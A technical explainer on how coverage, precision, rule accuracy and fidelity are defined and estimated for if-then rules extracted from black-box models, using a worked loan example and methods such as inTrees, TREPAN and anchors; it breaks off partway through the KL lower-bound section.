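# Confidence and coverage figures for if-then rules extracted from black-box models, and how searching for rules distorts them

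## What an extracted rule claims and which figures come with it

An extracted rule is an if-then statement about what a machine-learning model predicts, used when nobody can read the model's inner workings directly. It links one or more conditions on the input to a prediction. For example, a rule might state that if a loan applicant has held the same job for ten years and asks for less than $5,000, the model predicts that the applicant will repay. Few such rules hold without exception, so two figures usually accompany them. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the conditions. Precision, which much of the literature calls confidence, is the share of those inputs for which the model makes the stated prediction. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know what the analyst counted, over which inputs, and how the rule was chosen.

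### Black-box models and the rules people extract from them

A black-box model is a trained model, written f, whose outputs an observer can see but whose workings they cannot read. Standard examples are deep neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists credit scores, insurance risk and health status among the things such systems predict, and gives several reasons for wanting an explanation. Some reasons are legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people some claim to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagree about how much. Other reasons concern arbitrariness. In a study of 500,000 records cited in the survey, 29% of consumers had credit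 scores at least fifty points apart at Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. Explanations can also reveal faults, as with an image classifier in the survey that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the use of rules to address such worries to the end of the 1980s, when a routine by Gallant extracted logical rules from a simple neural network. Some later methods build their rules from the network's individual units, so they need access to its internals. Others, called pedagogical methods, use only inputs and outputs, which makes them suitable for a black box.

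Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, writes a rule in the standard form IF f1 AND f2 AND … AND fL THEN class = c, where each f is a condition that tests one attribute, such as "age below 25". (These f's are unrelated to the model f.) The conditions together form the body, or antecedent, and the class is the head, or consequent. A rule covers an input when the input meets every condition.

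One way to get such rules is to train a decision tree as a surrogate, meaning a small readable model that imitates f. Each path from the tree's root to a leaf is a rule. Another way is to start from a single prediction and search for conditions that are enough to produce it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, did this for a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly. One of their rules is that if the applicant's FICO score, a common US credit score, is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan. They prefer rules to explanations that weight each input feature, because a list of weights does not show where it stops applying. A rule applies when its conditions hold, which anyone can check.

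### The figures and the loan example

Write A(x) = 1 when input x meets all the conditions, c for the rule's class and y for the true label of x. Let D be the reference distribution, the population of inputs, real or synthetic, over which the figures are defined. Then:

- Coverage = P(A(x) = 1), the probability that an input from D meets the conditions.
- Precision = P(f(x) = c | A(x) = 1), the probability that the model predicts c when the conditions hold.
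- Rule accuracy = P(y = c | A(x) = 1), the probability that the true label is c when the conditions hold.
- Support = the number of sampled inputs with A(x) = 1. It is a count and depends on the size of the sample.
- Fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x)), where g is a whole rule set or surrogate that assigns a class to every input.

Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage and precision this way, with c set to the model's prediction for the input being explained. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a method for speeding up the search for such rules, uses the same formulas. The probabilities are unknown in practice, so the analyst estimates them from the corresponding proportions in a sample, sometimes with smoothing and preferably with an interval.

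An invented example supplies the numbers throughout. A lender has 2,000 past applications and granted every loan, so it knows who repaid. It now runs a model f on these applications. The model predicts "will repay" or "will default" for each one and approves the 1,200 for which it predicts "will repay". The rule is the one about long employment and small loans, with "will repay" as its class. Fifty applications meet its conditions. The model approves 47 of them, and 41 of the 50 applicants repaid.

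| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Support | count of covered applications | 50 |
| Coverage | 50 / 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Precision | 47 / 50 | 94% |
| Rule accuracy | 41 / 50 | 82% |

The rule's 94% confidence means little without the model's overall approval rate, which is 1,200 / 2,000, or 60%. Hahsler (2015), in *A Probabilistic Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules*, points out that a common consequent produces high confidence even when the conditions have no connection to it. If the model approved 94% of all applicants, a rule about those born on a Tuesday would probably also have a confidence of about 94%. Here the confidence is 34 percentage points above the base rate, so the conditions do identify a group that the model approves more often than applicants overall.

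The table omits fidelity because fidelity needs a prediction for every application, and the rule alone gives none for the other 1,950. The model declines 800 applications, 3 of them covered by the rule. If the analyst adds a default that declines everyone else, the completed rule set agrees with the model on 47 + 797 = 844 applications, a fidelity of 42.2%. If the default approves everyone else instead, the rule set approves all 2,000 and agrees with the model on 1,200, a fidelity of 60%, although the rule and its precision have not changed.

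A single rule contributes to the fidelity of its set, and some methods measure that contribution directly. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, a 2017 paper on rule sets that imitate a model, counts for each rule the inputs it covers where the model's label differs from the rule's class.

The loan rule has a disagreement count of 3, by the measure used in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that an individual rule's fidelity may simply be its precision.

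### Agreement with the model and agreement with the truth

Precision and rule accuracy are easy to confuse because they have the same denominator. A rejected applicant or a regulator who wants to know how the model treats people with long employment and small loans needs the precision, 94%. The rule accuracy, 82%, is the relevant figure for a credit manager who is thinking of using the rule as a lending policy without the model.

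The difference between the two figures depends entirely on the model's mistakes among the covered inputs:

rule accuracy − precision = P(f(x) ≠ c and y = c | A(x) = 1) − P(f(x) = c and y ≠ c | A(x) = 1)

In the loan example, the first term on the right is the share of covered applicants whom the model wrongly declines, and the second is the share whom it wrongly approves. The difference is −12 percentage points, so the model wrongly approved six more applicants than it wrongly declined. Precision and rule accuracy don't determine how many mistakes of each kind it made. If all three declined applicants defaulted, the model made six mistakes and was right on 44 of the 50. If all three repaid, it wrongly declined three applicants and wrongly approved nine, and was right on 38. The model's own accuracy on this group could therefore be anywhere from 76% to 88%.

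The wolf classifier is a more extreme case. The rule "if there is snow in the background, the model predicts wolf" would have high precision but very low rule accuracy on a collection full of huskies in snow. Someone who ranked candidate rules by agreement with the true labels would discard this one, even though it describes the fault that an explanation should reveal.

Zhou formalised the conflict between fidelity and accuracy for whole rule sets. When the network misclassifies a test input, the rules cannot match both its answer and the correct one, so they lose either fidelity or accuracy. At 100% fidelity the rules can be no more accurate than the network, yet several researchers had found extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from. Zhou concluded that the field had confused two goals, and that evaluations should leave out fidelity when the network is a tool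 for getting an accurate, readable classifier, and leave out accuracy when the goal is to understand the network.

The distinction is sound, but the advice to drop one measure goes too far for anyone who audits a model. In the loan example, an auditor can infer from the gap between 94% and 82% that there were at least six wrong approvals in a group of fifty, but would miss them with only one figure.

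Experimental evidence also suggests that agreement with a model is a poor guide to agreement with the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates followed their network closely but missed the gains in prediction that set it apart from simpler models. In several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The experiments concern regression and whole surrogates, so they bear on if-then rules only by analogy, but the formula above shows how the same thing can happen to a single rule.

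Papers do not always observe this distinction. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) extracts rules from tree ensembles and reports a "precision" calculated from the true training labels. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta, 2024) reports a "confidence factor" that is also calculated from class labels in the data. Both are rule accuracies in the terms defined above. "Fidelity" is ambiguous too, since *Unifying VXAI* records work that computes it class by class against either the model's predictions or the true labels. A reader who finds "94%" beside an extracted rule has to look up what the paper compared the rule's class with.

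### Every figure is relative to a reference distribution

All the probabilities above are taken over D, so they can change when D changes, even if the rule and the model stay the same. In the loan example, D is the population of applications from which the lender's 2,000 are a sample. Coverage would be lower at a branch in a university town, where few people have held a job for ten years. Precision could change too, because the applicants there who meet the conditions may differ in income or existing debt, which the model also uses.

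D is often partly artificial. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values that the rule mentions and fill in the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, they replace the words outside the rule with similar ones. For images, they paste another picture over the parts that the rule leaves free, and they concede that the result is quite unrealistic. Precision remains well defined in all these cases, since the model returns a prediction for any input. Rule accuracy, however, depends on the true outcome, which nobody can observe for an invented loan applicant. Methods that generate their own inputs can therefore measure agreement with the model on any number of them, but can't measure agreement with the truth unless somebody labels the inputs.

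Perfect agreement on a sample also doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs. Even if the model had approved all 50 covered applicants, it could still have refused the 51st. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that most surrogates have to match the model only on a finite set of inputs, and distinguishes them from methods that require the same output everywhere in the domain of interest.

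### Words with more than one meaning

Much of the vocabulary comes from fields that had no black-box models. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, studied supermarket purchases and gave the example rule that 90% of transactions with bread and butter also include milk. They called the 90% the rule's confidence factor. Fürnkranz lists precision, confidence and rule accuracy as three names for one measure. Treating them as one measure does no harm when a program learns rules directly from labelled data, because a rule's prediction can then be compared only with the label. The prediction of a rule extracted from a model can be compared with either the label or the model's output, and these comparisons give two different measures.

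"Confidence" also has a statistical sense. "The rule holds with 95% confidence" can mean either that the model gives the rule's class on 95% of covered inputs or that the analyst used an interval procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Hahsler's reference list of measures includes both senses: "confidence" is a proportion, and "hyper-confidence" is a confidence level. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the confusion by using two symbols, requiring a rule to have precision of at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. They set τ to 0.95 in their examples, which does not determine δ.

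"Support" is the term most likely to confuse readers who move between fields. Agrawal and colleagues define it as the fraction of records that meet both the conditions and the conclusion. By that definition, the loan rule has a support count of 47, or 2.35% of the applications, when the conclusion is the model's approval. Obregon's support count, like the one defined above, includes every record that meets the conditions, which gives 50. Association-rule miners call this 50 the support of the left-hand side, and Hahsler calls its share of all records, 2.5%, "coverage". Dividing 2.35% by 2.5% gives the precision, 94%.

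Statisticians also use "coverage" to describe intervals. A 95% interval has good coverage when it contains the true value about 95% of the time, which is unrelated to how many applicants meet a rule's conditions. The full phrase "interval coverage" distinguishes this meaning from rule coverage. The word's meaning also varies within rule learning. Fürnkranz uses it for the proportion of examples that a rule covers and, a few pages later, for the number of covered examples that belong to the rule's class. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta apply it to a whole rule set, as the share of records that trigger at least one rule.

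### Rules fixed in advance and rules chosen afterwards

A credit officer might have written the loan rule before anyone ran the model, to see how it treats steady employees. Or a program might have tried many combinations of conditions on the same 2,000 applications and kept this one because 47 out of 50 looked impressive. Even a small dataset allows many candidate rules; Fürnkranz counts 109 for a single class in a toy dataset of 18 people and four attributes. The counts of 50, 47 and 41, and every figure in the table, would be the same either way.

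The 94% is an unbiased estimate for the officer's rule. It is probably too high for the program's rule, because a search that keeps the best-looking candidate tends to pick rules that did well in the sample by chance. The expected excess is called the rule's optimism.

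## Computing coverage and precision from a set of records

An analyst who has a table of records and can run the model on them can compute a rule's coverage and precision by counting. The analyst may compare the rule's class with the true labels or with the model's predictions, and may count rows that the model or the rule search has already used. Published methods differ on both points, and researchers often don't draw attention to the differences.

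### Reading rules out of a tree ensemble

A random forest or a set of boosted trees already contains rules, one for each path from a tree's root to a leaf. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) introduced inTrees, a framework and software package that collects these paths from every tree. This requires access to the trees, which a strict black box would not give.

Deng attaches three figures to each rule. Frequency is the rule's coverage, error is the share of covered records that the rule misclassifies, and length is the number of conditions.

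"Misclassifies" refers here to the true outcome. Deng distrusts the leaf's own prediction because each tree in a random forest grows from only part of the training data. inTrees can instead give each set of conditions the most common true class among all the training records that satisfy them. It would describe the loan rule by a frequency of 0.025, an error of 0.18 and a length of 2. The error is 9 out of 50, which corresponds to the rule accuracy of 82%, and the output would not include the precision of 94%. If the forest is wrong about most of the records on a path, inTrees can even give the rule a class that the forest rarely predicts there. The formulas don't require true labels, however, so an analyst who wants precision can put f's predictions in the outcome column before counting.

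Deng illustrates the method with 100 simulated teams, each with ten of twenty players. A team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 takes part. A forest of 100 trees gave 1,835 distinct sets of conditions. One of the resulting rules, with a frequency of 0.07 and an error of 0, was that a team loses if players 1, 2 and 19 all sit out. Player 19 has no effect on the result, and inTrees removes such conditions by deleting them one at a time and checking whether the error rises by more than a threshold. Without the condition on player 19, the frequency rose to 0.22 and the error stayed at 0. Any such edit changes which records the rule covers, so frequency and error must be recalculated.

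Rules taken from a forest's own paths need not reproduce the forest's predictions, as Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Random Forests*, a comparison of twelve interpretation methods. Obregon measured the disagreement on 23 datasets. Rule lists from inTrees agreed with their random forest on 88.2% of held-out records on average, and with boosted trees on 86.5%, so someone using such a list to predict the model's output would be wrong about one time in eight.

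RuleCOSI+, which Obregon and Jung published in 2023 and which Obregon's RCProb extends, builds new rules by combining rules from different trees. It starts by pairing the rules of the first tree with those of the next, and each candidate has the conditions of both rules in its pair. It discards candidates with too little coverage or precision, prunes the remaining set, and deletes conditions that seem unnecessary. It keeps the new set if it improves on the previous one, then repeats the process for every tree. Like inTrees, it computes coverage and precision on the training records, comparing each rule's predictions with the true labels.

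In Obregon's experiments, 72.6% of the non-default rules that RuleCOSI+ extracted from random forests had a stated probability of exactly 1.0, as did 71.5% of those it extracted from boosted trees. Among rules that applied to one to nine held-out records, the stated probability exceeded the figure computed from those records by an average of 19 percentage points for random forests and 21 for boosted trees.

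### Fitting a surrogate to the model's outputs

The simplest way to get precision is to replace every label in the table with f's prediction and fit an ordinary decision tree. Mairhöfer and colleagues call this oracle coaching, with the black-box model as the oracle. A tree algorithm such as CART repeatedly splits the records so that the predictions within each part become more uniform. The precision of a leaf's rule on the records in that leaf is the share of them with the majority prediction.

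Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used such a tree as a baseline in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* and computed its F1 score against both references. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. A neural network that predicted the origin of wines scored 0.795 against the truth. The baseline tree scored 0.751 against the truth and 0.905 against the network, so it matched the network's predictions more closely than the wines' true origins.

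Which figure an algorithm produces depends on whether it is trained on observed outcomes or on a model's predictions. SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit are rule learners designed to predict observed outcomes, but Mairhöfer and colleagues used them as surrogates by training them on the forest's predictions.

Surrogate trees soon run short of records. A tree with five levels of splits has 32 leaves, so the lender's 2,000 applications would leave an average of 62 or 63 per leaf, and many leaves would get far fewer. But f can label any input, including an invented one, so the analyst can make more. Craven and Shavlik did this in 1996 with TREPAN, a program that extracts a tree from a trained neural network. When too few training records reach a node, TREPAN generates additional inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to it and asks the network to label them. It expands first the node with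 the largest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. For a node that corresponds to the loan rule, these are the rule's coverage and precision. The product is 0.025 × 0.06 = 0.0015, or 3 disagreements in 2,000 applications.

A later method, by Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generates inputs at every node. It first fits a distribution P to the training records, as a mixture of bell curves. To split a node, it draws n inputs from P that satisfy the node's conditions C, labels them with f, and looks for the split that most reduces the weighted Gini impurity:

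H(f, C) = (1 − Σ_y P(f(x) = y | C)²) × P(C).

With two classes, this is 2p(1 − p) times the coverage, where p is the precision. For the loan rule, it is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 × 0.025, or about 0.0028. The algorithm therefore estimates coverage and precision throughout the search, well before any rule is reported.

The extra inputs improved fidelity. On held-out real records labelled by f, Bastani and colleagues' trees beat CART in all twelve comparisons, though some margins were tiny. On a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 records, the F1 score against a random forest rose from 0.818 to 0.900. They also proved that, as n grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples from P. The theorem does not imply that this limiting tree agrees with f. Convergence can also be slow. With 20,000 samples, trees from separate runs on a diabetes model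 matched at only 67% of corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for an older sampling method.

Figures computed on generated inputs also describe a different population from the real one. Bastani and colleagues let the features vary independently within each component of the mixture. For the lender, such a distribution might contain 22-year-olds with twenty years in the same job. A leaf's precision over these inputs can be estimated very exactly and still differ from its precision among real applicants. The lender could grow the tree on generated inputs and then compute the figures for its leaves on real applications.

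| Method | Source of the rules | Rule's class compared with | Records behind the rule's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | paths in the ensemble | true labels | training records |
| RuleCOSI+ | merged paths from several trees | true labels | training records |
| Surrogate tree (CART) | new tree | f's predictions | training records |
| TREPAN | new tree | f's predictions | training records and generated inputs |
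| Model extraction (Bastani and colleagues) | new tree | f's predictions | generated inputs |

Training records cause a problem even in the rows of the table that compare the rule with f's predictions. A random forest with deep trees reproduces nearly all the labels it learned from, so an auditor who computes precision and rule accuracy on its training data will find almost no gap between them. On later applications, the gap might be as large as the loan rule's 12 points. Records not used to train f avoid this problem, and they need no labels if the auditor wants only precision.

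### Ordered lists and unordered sets

Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a decision tree, so the rules of a single tree never overlap. Rules from several trees do overlap, as do rules from one tree after someone deletes some of their conditions. A set of overlapping rules needs a method for settling conflicts, and the choice of method affects what each rule's figures mean.

In an ordered list, also called a decision list, the first rule whose conditions hold makes the prediction. Programs usually build such lists by separate-and-conquer, which Janssen and Fürnkranz, in *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, describe as a loop: find one good rule, remove the records it covers, and search again among the rest. The counts for the k-th rule include only what the first k − 1 rules left behind. Its precision is then

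P(f(x) = c | A_k(x) = 1 and A_1(x) = … = A_{k−1}(x) = 0),

where A_j(x) = 1 means that x meets the conditions of rule j. The words "otherwise, if" belong to the rule as much as its printed conditions do.

Earlier rules in the list can raise or lower the loan rule's precision without any change to its wording. Suppose an earlier rule approves everyone with an income above $80,000, and that 30 of the 50 covered applicants earn that much, all of them approved by the model. The loan rule is left with 20 applications, of which the model approves 17, so its coverage falls to 1% and its precision to 85%. Suppose instead that the earlier rule predicts default for anyone with a recent missed payment, and that it applies to five of the 50, including all three whom the model declines. The loan rule then keeps 45 applications and has a precision of 100%.

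Deng's list for the simulated teams has three rules with frequencies of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which add up to 1 because each record is counted under only one rule. The last, the default rule "otherwise the team loses", has an error of 0, but predicting a loss for all 100 teams would be wrong 56 times. Deng warns in a note that each rule's figures come from the iteration in which the algorithm chose it and may differ from those over the whole training set.

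RuleCOSI+ figures are harder to compare with held-out data because Obregon defines a rule's stated precision over all training records that meet its conditions, but its held-out precision only over records that no earlier rule has matched. Part of the gap of roughly 20 points may therefore come from the order of the rules. The rest has other causes, such as small counts and the search itself.

Unordered sets avoid the problem, since each rule's figures come from all the records. In its unordered mode, the older rule learner CN2 learns the rules for each class by treating all other classes as counterexamples. When an input meets the conditions of several rules, the program has to choose among them. Sulzmann and Fürnkranz, in *Probability Estimation and Aggregation for Rule Learning*, let the rule with the highest estimated probability decide. Changing how the program estimates that probability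 can then change the set's predictions and fidelity, even though the rules' conditions and classes stay the same. Anyone quoting a single rule should use figures counted on all the records, which means recounting if the rule comes from an ordered list.

### Intervals for a rule fixed in advance

Suppose the credit officer wrote the loan rule before seeing any of the 2,000 applications. Its precision p is then a fixed, unknown number, and each covered application is a trial in which the model either approves or does not. If n applications meet the conditions, the number K that the model approves follows a binomial distribution:

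P(K = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The same model describes coverage, with 2,000 trials and 50 successes. It assumes that the applications are independent draws from the reference distribution and that neither the rule nor f depends on them. Ten near-identical applications from one family business would count as ten trials but carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

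Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, finds a lower bound by asking how small p could be before the observed result became implausible. For a one-sided 95% bound, L is the value that solves

Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) L^i (1 − L)^(n − i) = 0.05.

With k = 47 and n = 50, L is about 0.852. If the model approved 85.2% of such applicants, a sample of 50 would contain 47 or more approvals only 5% of the time. The officer can therefore report an estimate of 94% and a lower bound of about 85%.

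When the model gives the rule's class for every covered record, the sum has a single term and L = 0.05^(1/n). For 20 out of 20, the bound is about 0.861. That result therefore supports a claim hardly any stronger than 47 out of 50 does, even though the printed figures are 100% and 94%. With no disagreements, a rule must cover at least 59 records for the lower bound to exceed 0.95.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, has a closed formula. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95%, its limits are

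(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For the loan rule's precision, the Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 97.9%, and the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval from 83.5% to 98.7%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 87.4% to 100.6%, which includes impossible values and puts the lower limit too high. Clopper-Pearson guarantees an interval coverage of at least 95% for every p, but it is somewhat wider. Wilson's interval coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it for particular values of p, so Clopper-Pearson is safer when someone will treat the lower bound as a guarantee.

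The rule covers 50 of the 2,000 records, so the Wilson interval for its coverage is about 1.9% to 3.3%. At those rates, the rule would apply, on average, to between 190 and 330 of the lender's next 10,000 applications.

Rule accuracy, 41 out of 50, has a Wilson interval of 69.2% to 90.2%, which overlaps the interval for precision. Because both figures come from the same 50 applications, the overlap does not show that the two could be equal. The comparison depends on how unevenly the model's mistakes are split between wrong approvals and wrong declines. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, a split as uneven as six wrong approvals and no wrong declines would arise only about 3% of the time, while one as uneven as nine wrong approvals and three wrong declines would arise about 15% of the time. The lender has to look at the individual mistakes to judge how much weight to give the 12-point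 gap.

### Smoothed estimates

Smoothing changes the estimate itself instead of adding an interval to it, which is useful when a program has to rank thousands of rules by one score. Sulzmann and Fürnkranz give the usual reason for smoothing, which is that a rule that covers only a few records easily gets an extreme proportion. For example, a rule that covers one application has a precision of either 0% or 100%.

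The Laplace estimate adds one imaginary record of each class. With C classes, it is

(k + 1) / (n + C).

For the loan rule this is 48/52, or 0.923. The m-estimate generalises the idea by adding m imaginary records that are divided among the classes in proportion to a prior probability π:

(k + mπ) / (n + m).

The Laplace estimate is the special case in which m = C and π = 1/C. For a rule's precision, the natural prior is the share of all inputs to which f assigns the rule's class. In the loan example that share is 60%, so with m = 10 the rule's estimate is (47 + 6)/60, or 0.883. Programs written for labelled data take the prior from the true labels, which pulls the estimate toward the wrong base rate unless the analyst has replaced those labels with f's outputs.

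The choice of m can reverse a ranking. The raw proportion and the Laplace estimate both rank a rule that is correct on all 20 of the records it covers above the loan rule. With a prior of 60%, the m-estimate ranks the loan rule higher once m exceeds about 6.7. Deciding which order is right requires a judgment, beyond the data, about how much weight to give a small, perfect record.

Experiments give some guidance, though they all used true labels rather than a model's predictions. Sulzmann and Fürnkranz tested several estimates on 33 datasets with rules from Ripper, a widely used rule learner. For ordered rules without pruning, the m-estimates with m = 2 and m = 5 were significantly better than the raw proportion. With pruning, the differences were smaller. They judged the estimates by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the records. Estimates that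 were all ten points too high could have scored just as well, so the result supports smoothing for ranking but does not show whether the smoothed figures were correct.

Janssen and Fürnkranz used the same formulas to score rules during the search. Tuned on 27 datasets, their best value was m = 22.466, several times larger. On 30 other datasets, rules found with it classified 78.7% of records correctly, against 76.9% for Laplace and 76.2% for the raw proportion, and the rule sets were less than half as long. They describe Laplace as still prone to serious overfitting without pruning. But when they put the tuned m-estimate into CN2, Laplace did slightly better. A value near 22 therefore suits their search procedure, but there is little reason to use it for reporting the precision of a rule fixed in advance. At that setting, the loan rule's estimated precision would be 0.835, below its one-sided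 lower bound.

For a fixed rule, the raw proportion is unbiased. Smoothing usually biases the estimate toward the prior but makes it vary less from sample to sample. With 50 covered records, the Laplace correction changes the estimate by less than two percentage points, and with 5,000 the change is negligible.

### The pessimistic error bound

Pruning programs use a related device to decide whether a condition is worth keeping. They replace a rule's observed error with an upper limit on it, so that a rule with few records pays a penalty. Quinlan's decision-tree program C4.5 made the approach popular. RuleCOSI+ uses this version, as Obregon restates it:

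e_upper = (e + z²/2n + z √(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where e is the observed error and n the support. This is the upper limit of Wilson's interval, applied to errors. A setting c determines z as the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability c/2, so a smaller c means more pessimism. At c = 0.25, one of the values Obregon tried, z is about 1.15.

Measured against f's predictions, the loan rule has an observed error of 3/50, or 6%, and a pessimistic error of 11.1%. Suppose a longer version adds a third condition, that the applicant owns a home, and covers only six of the 50 applications, all approved. Its observed error is 0, but its pessimistic error is 18.1%. Deleting the third condition lowers the pessimistic error to 11.1%, so the program deletes it. If the longer rule had covered eleven or more applications without an error, the program would have kept the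 condition. RuleCOSI+ itself compares the rule with the true labels, so it would count 9 errors in 50 for the shorter version and calculate a pessimistic error of 25.0%.

The table applies the different formulas to three counts of agreement with f. The m-estimates use the model's 60% approval rate as the prior.

| Estimate | 47 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
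| Laplace, two classes | 0.923 | 0.955 | 0.857 |
| m-estimate, m = 10 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.733 |
| One minus pessimistic error, c = 0.25 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.791 |
| One-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound | 0.852 | 0.861 | 0.549 |

Every correction adjusts for small counts, so it separates 5 out of 5 from 20 out of 20, which the raw proportion treats as equal. Only the correction in the last row has a stated error rate for a single fixed rule. The pessimistic error does not, because pruning uses it as a penalised score and computes it repeatedly on the records used to build the rule.

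None of these formulas accounts for the number of rules the analyst tried. The loan rule's lower bound is 0.852 whether the officer wrote the rule in advance or a program chose it from thousands of candidates. In Deng's results for a dataset of 214 glass samples, the most accurate inTrees rule with a frequency above 0.1 covered 29 samples and had no errors. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives a lower bound of 0.90 for that rule's accuracy. But inTrees worked with up to 2,000 sets of conditions per dataset in those experiments, and the bound's 95% confidence level holds only for a rule chosen without looking at how any of the candidates performed.

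## Computing the figures by querying the model: the anchors method

Only 50 of the lender's 2,000 applications meet the loan rule's conditions, but an analyst who can query the model can generate more, as TREPAN does at the nodes of its trees. The anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues, which explains one prediction at a time, also generates inputs as it searches for a rule. It accepts a rule only when a lower bound on the rule's precision is high enough. The same search picks the rule and produces the bound, so the bound has to account for the other rules the search tried.

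### Sampling around one prediction

Suppose the lender's model approves an applicant x who has held the same job for twelve years and wants to borrow $4,000. An anchor for this prediction is a rule A that x satisfies and that nearly guarantees approval however the rest of the application changes. The method tests this by drawing variants z of x from a perturbation distribution D. D(z | A) is D restricted to variants that satisfy A. The rule's precision and coverage, prec(A) and cov(A), are defined as before, with D as the reference distribution and f(x) as the rule's class. The program can generate a thousand covered applicants as easily as fifty, so the precision estimate for a rule with low coverage no longer has to be imprecise.

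Nobody can compute prec(A) exactly for an arbitrary model, so Ribeiro and colleagues require only that

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The rule's true precision is a fixed number, so the probability comes from the random samples. A procedure that satisfies the condition should accept a rule with precision below τ at most a fraction δ of the time. Among the rules that qualify, the goal is to find the one with the highest coverage. If the lender's form has twelve fields, there are 4,095 non-empty sets of conditions that x satisfies, and each further field doubles the number, so the method searches only some of them.

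The choice of D can determine which rule the method returns. For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words, but Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official code by default replaces each of these words, with probability one half, with a placeholder for an unknown word. Take a model that calls a review positive when it contains both "great" and "food", and a review that contains "great" once and "food" five times. At least one "food" remains in 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%, of the variants. The rule "if the review contains 'great', the model predicts positive" therefore passes a 95% threshold, although the prediction also depends on "food". Lopardo and colleagues proved that anchors can omit a necessary word when it occurs often enough.

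### How the search chooses a rule

The search starts from the empty rule, which covers every input. In the first round, it makes one candidate from each feature of x, so the loan applicant's twelve fields give twelve candidates. It keeps the candidates with the highest precision and adds one more condition to each in the next round.

Finding the best candidates takes samples, and dividing the samples equally would waste most of them on candidates that are plainly bad. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate is a machine. A play consists of drawing one input that meets the candidate's conditions and asking f for its prediction, and it pays 1 if the prediction matches f(x) and 0 otherwise. The algorithm that allocates the plays, KL-LUCB, comes from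 Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. To find the single best candidate, it works as follows:

1. Compute an estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for each candidate's precision.
2. Take the candidate with the highest estimate, A, and whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound, A′.
3. Draw more samples for these two and update their figures.
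4. Stop when the upper bound of A′ is no more than ε above the lower bound of A. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The samples go to the leading candidate and its most plausible rival, which are the hardest to tell apart. If A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the result satisfies

P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the candidate chosen in a round may be up to ten percentage points less precise than the best one.

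A search that keeps only one rule per round can't undo a bad choice. The full method therefore uses beam search, which keeps the best B candidates in each round, with B = 10 in the 2018 experiments. The program samples each one further until the lower bound on its precision rises above τ or the upper bound falls below it. Of the rules whose lower bound is above τ, the program stores the one with the highest coverage. It then discards every candidate that covers less, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain.

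A rule that repeats every feature of x always passes, so the search always ends, but the rule it returns may be nearly useless. For one person whose predicted income was close to the model's decision boundary, the anchor had nine conditions, in a dataset with twelve features.

Not all software follows the last step. Lopardo and colleagues report that the default text implementation looks for the shortest passing rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and there is often no collection of documents to compute it from. Shorter rules tend to cover more, but a rule that requires the common words "not" and "bad" can cover more reviews than one that requires only the much rarer word "exquisite".

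### The KL lower bound, with numbers

The bounds use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a true rate q would account for an observed rate p̂:

KL(p̂, q) = p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)).

It is 0 when q equals p̂ and grows as they move apart. After n samples, the lower bound is the smallest q below p̂ for which

n × KL(p̂, q) ≤ β.

The threshold β determines how cautious the bound is. If a single rule and the sample size are both fixed in advance, β = ln(1/δ) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

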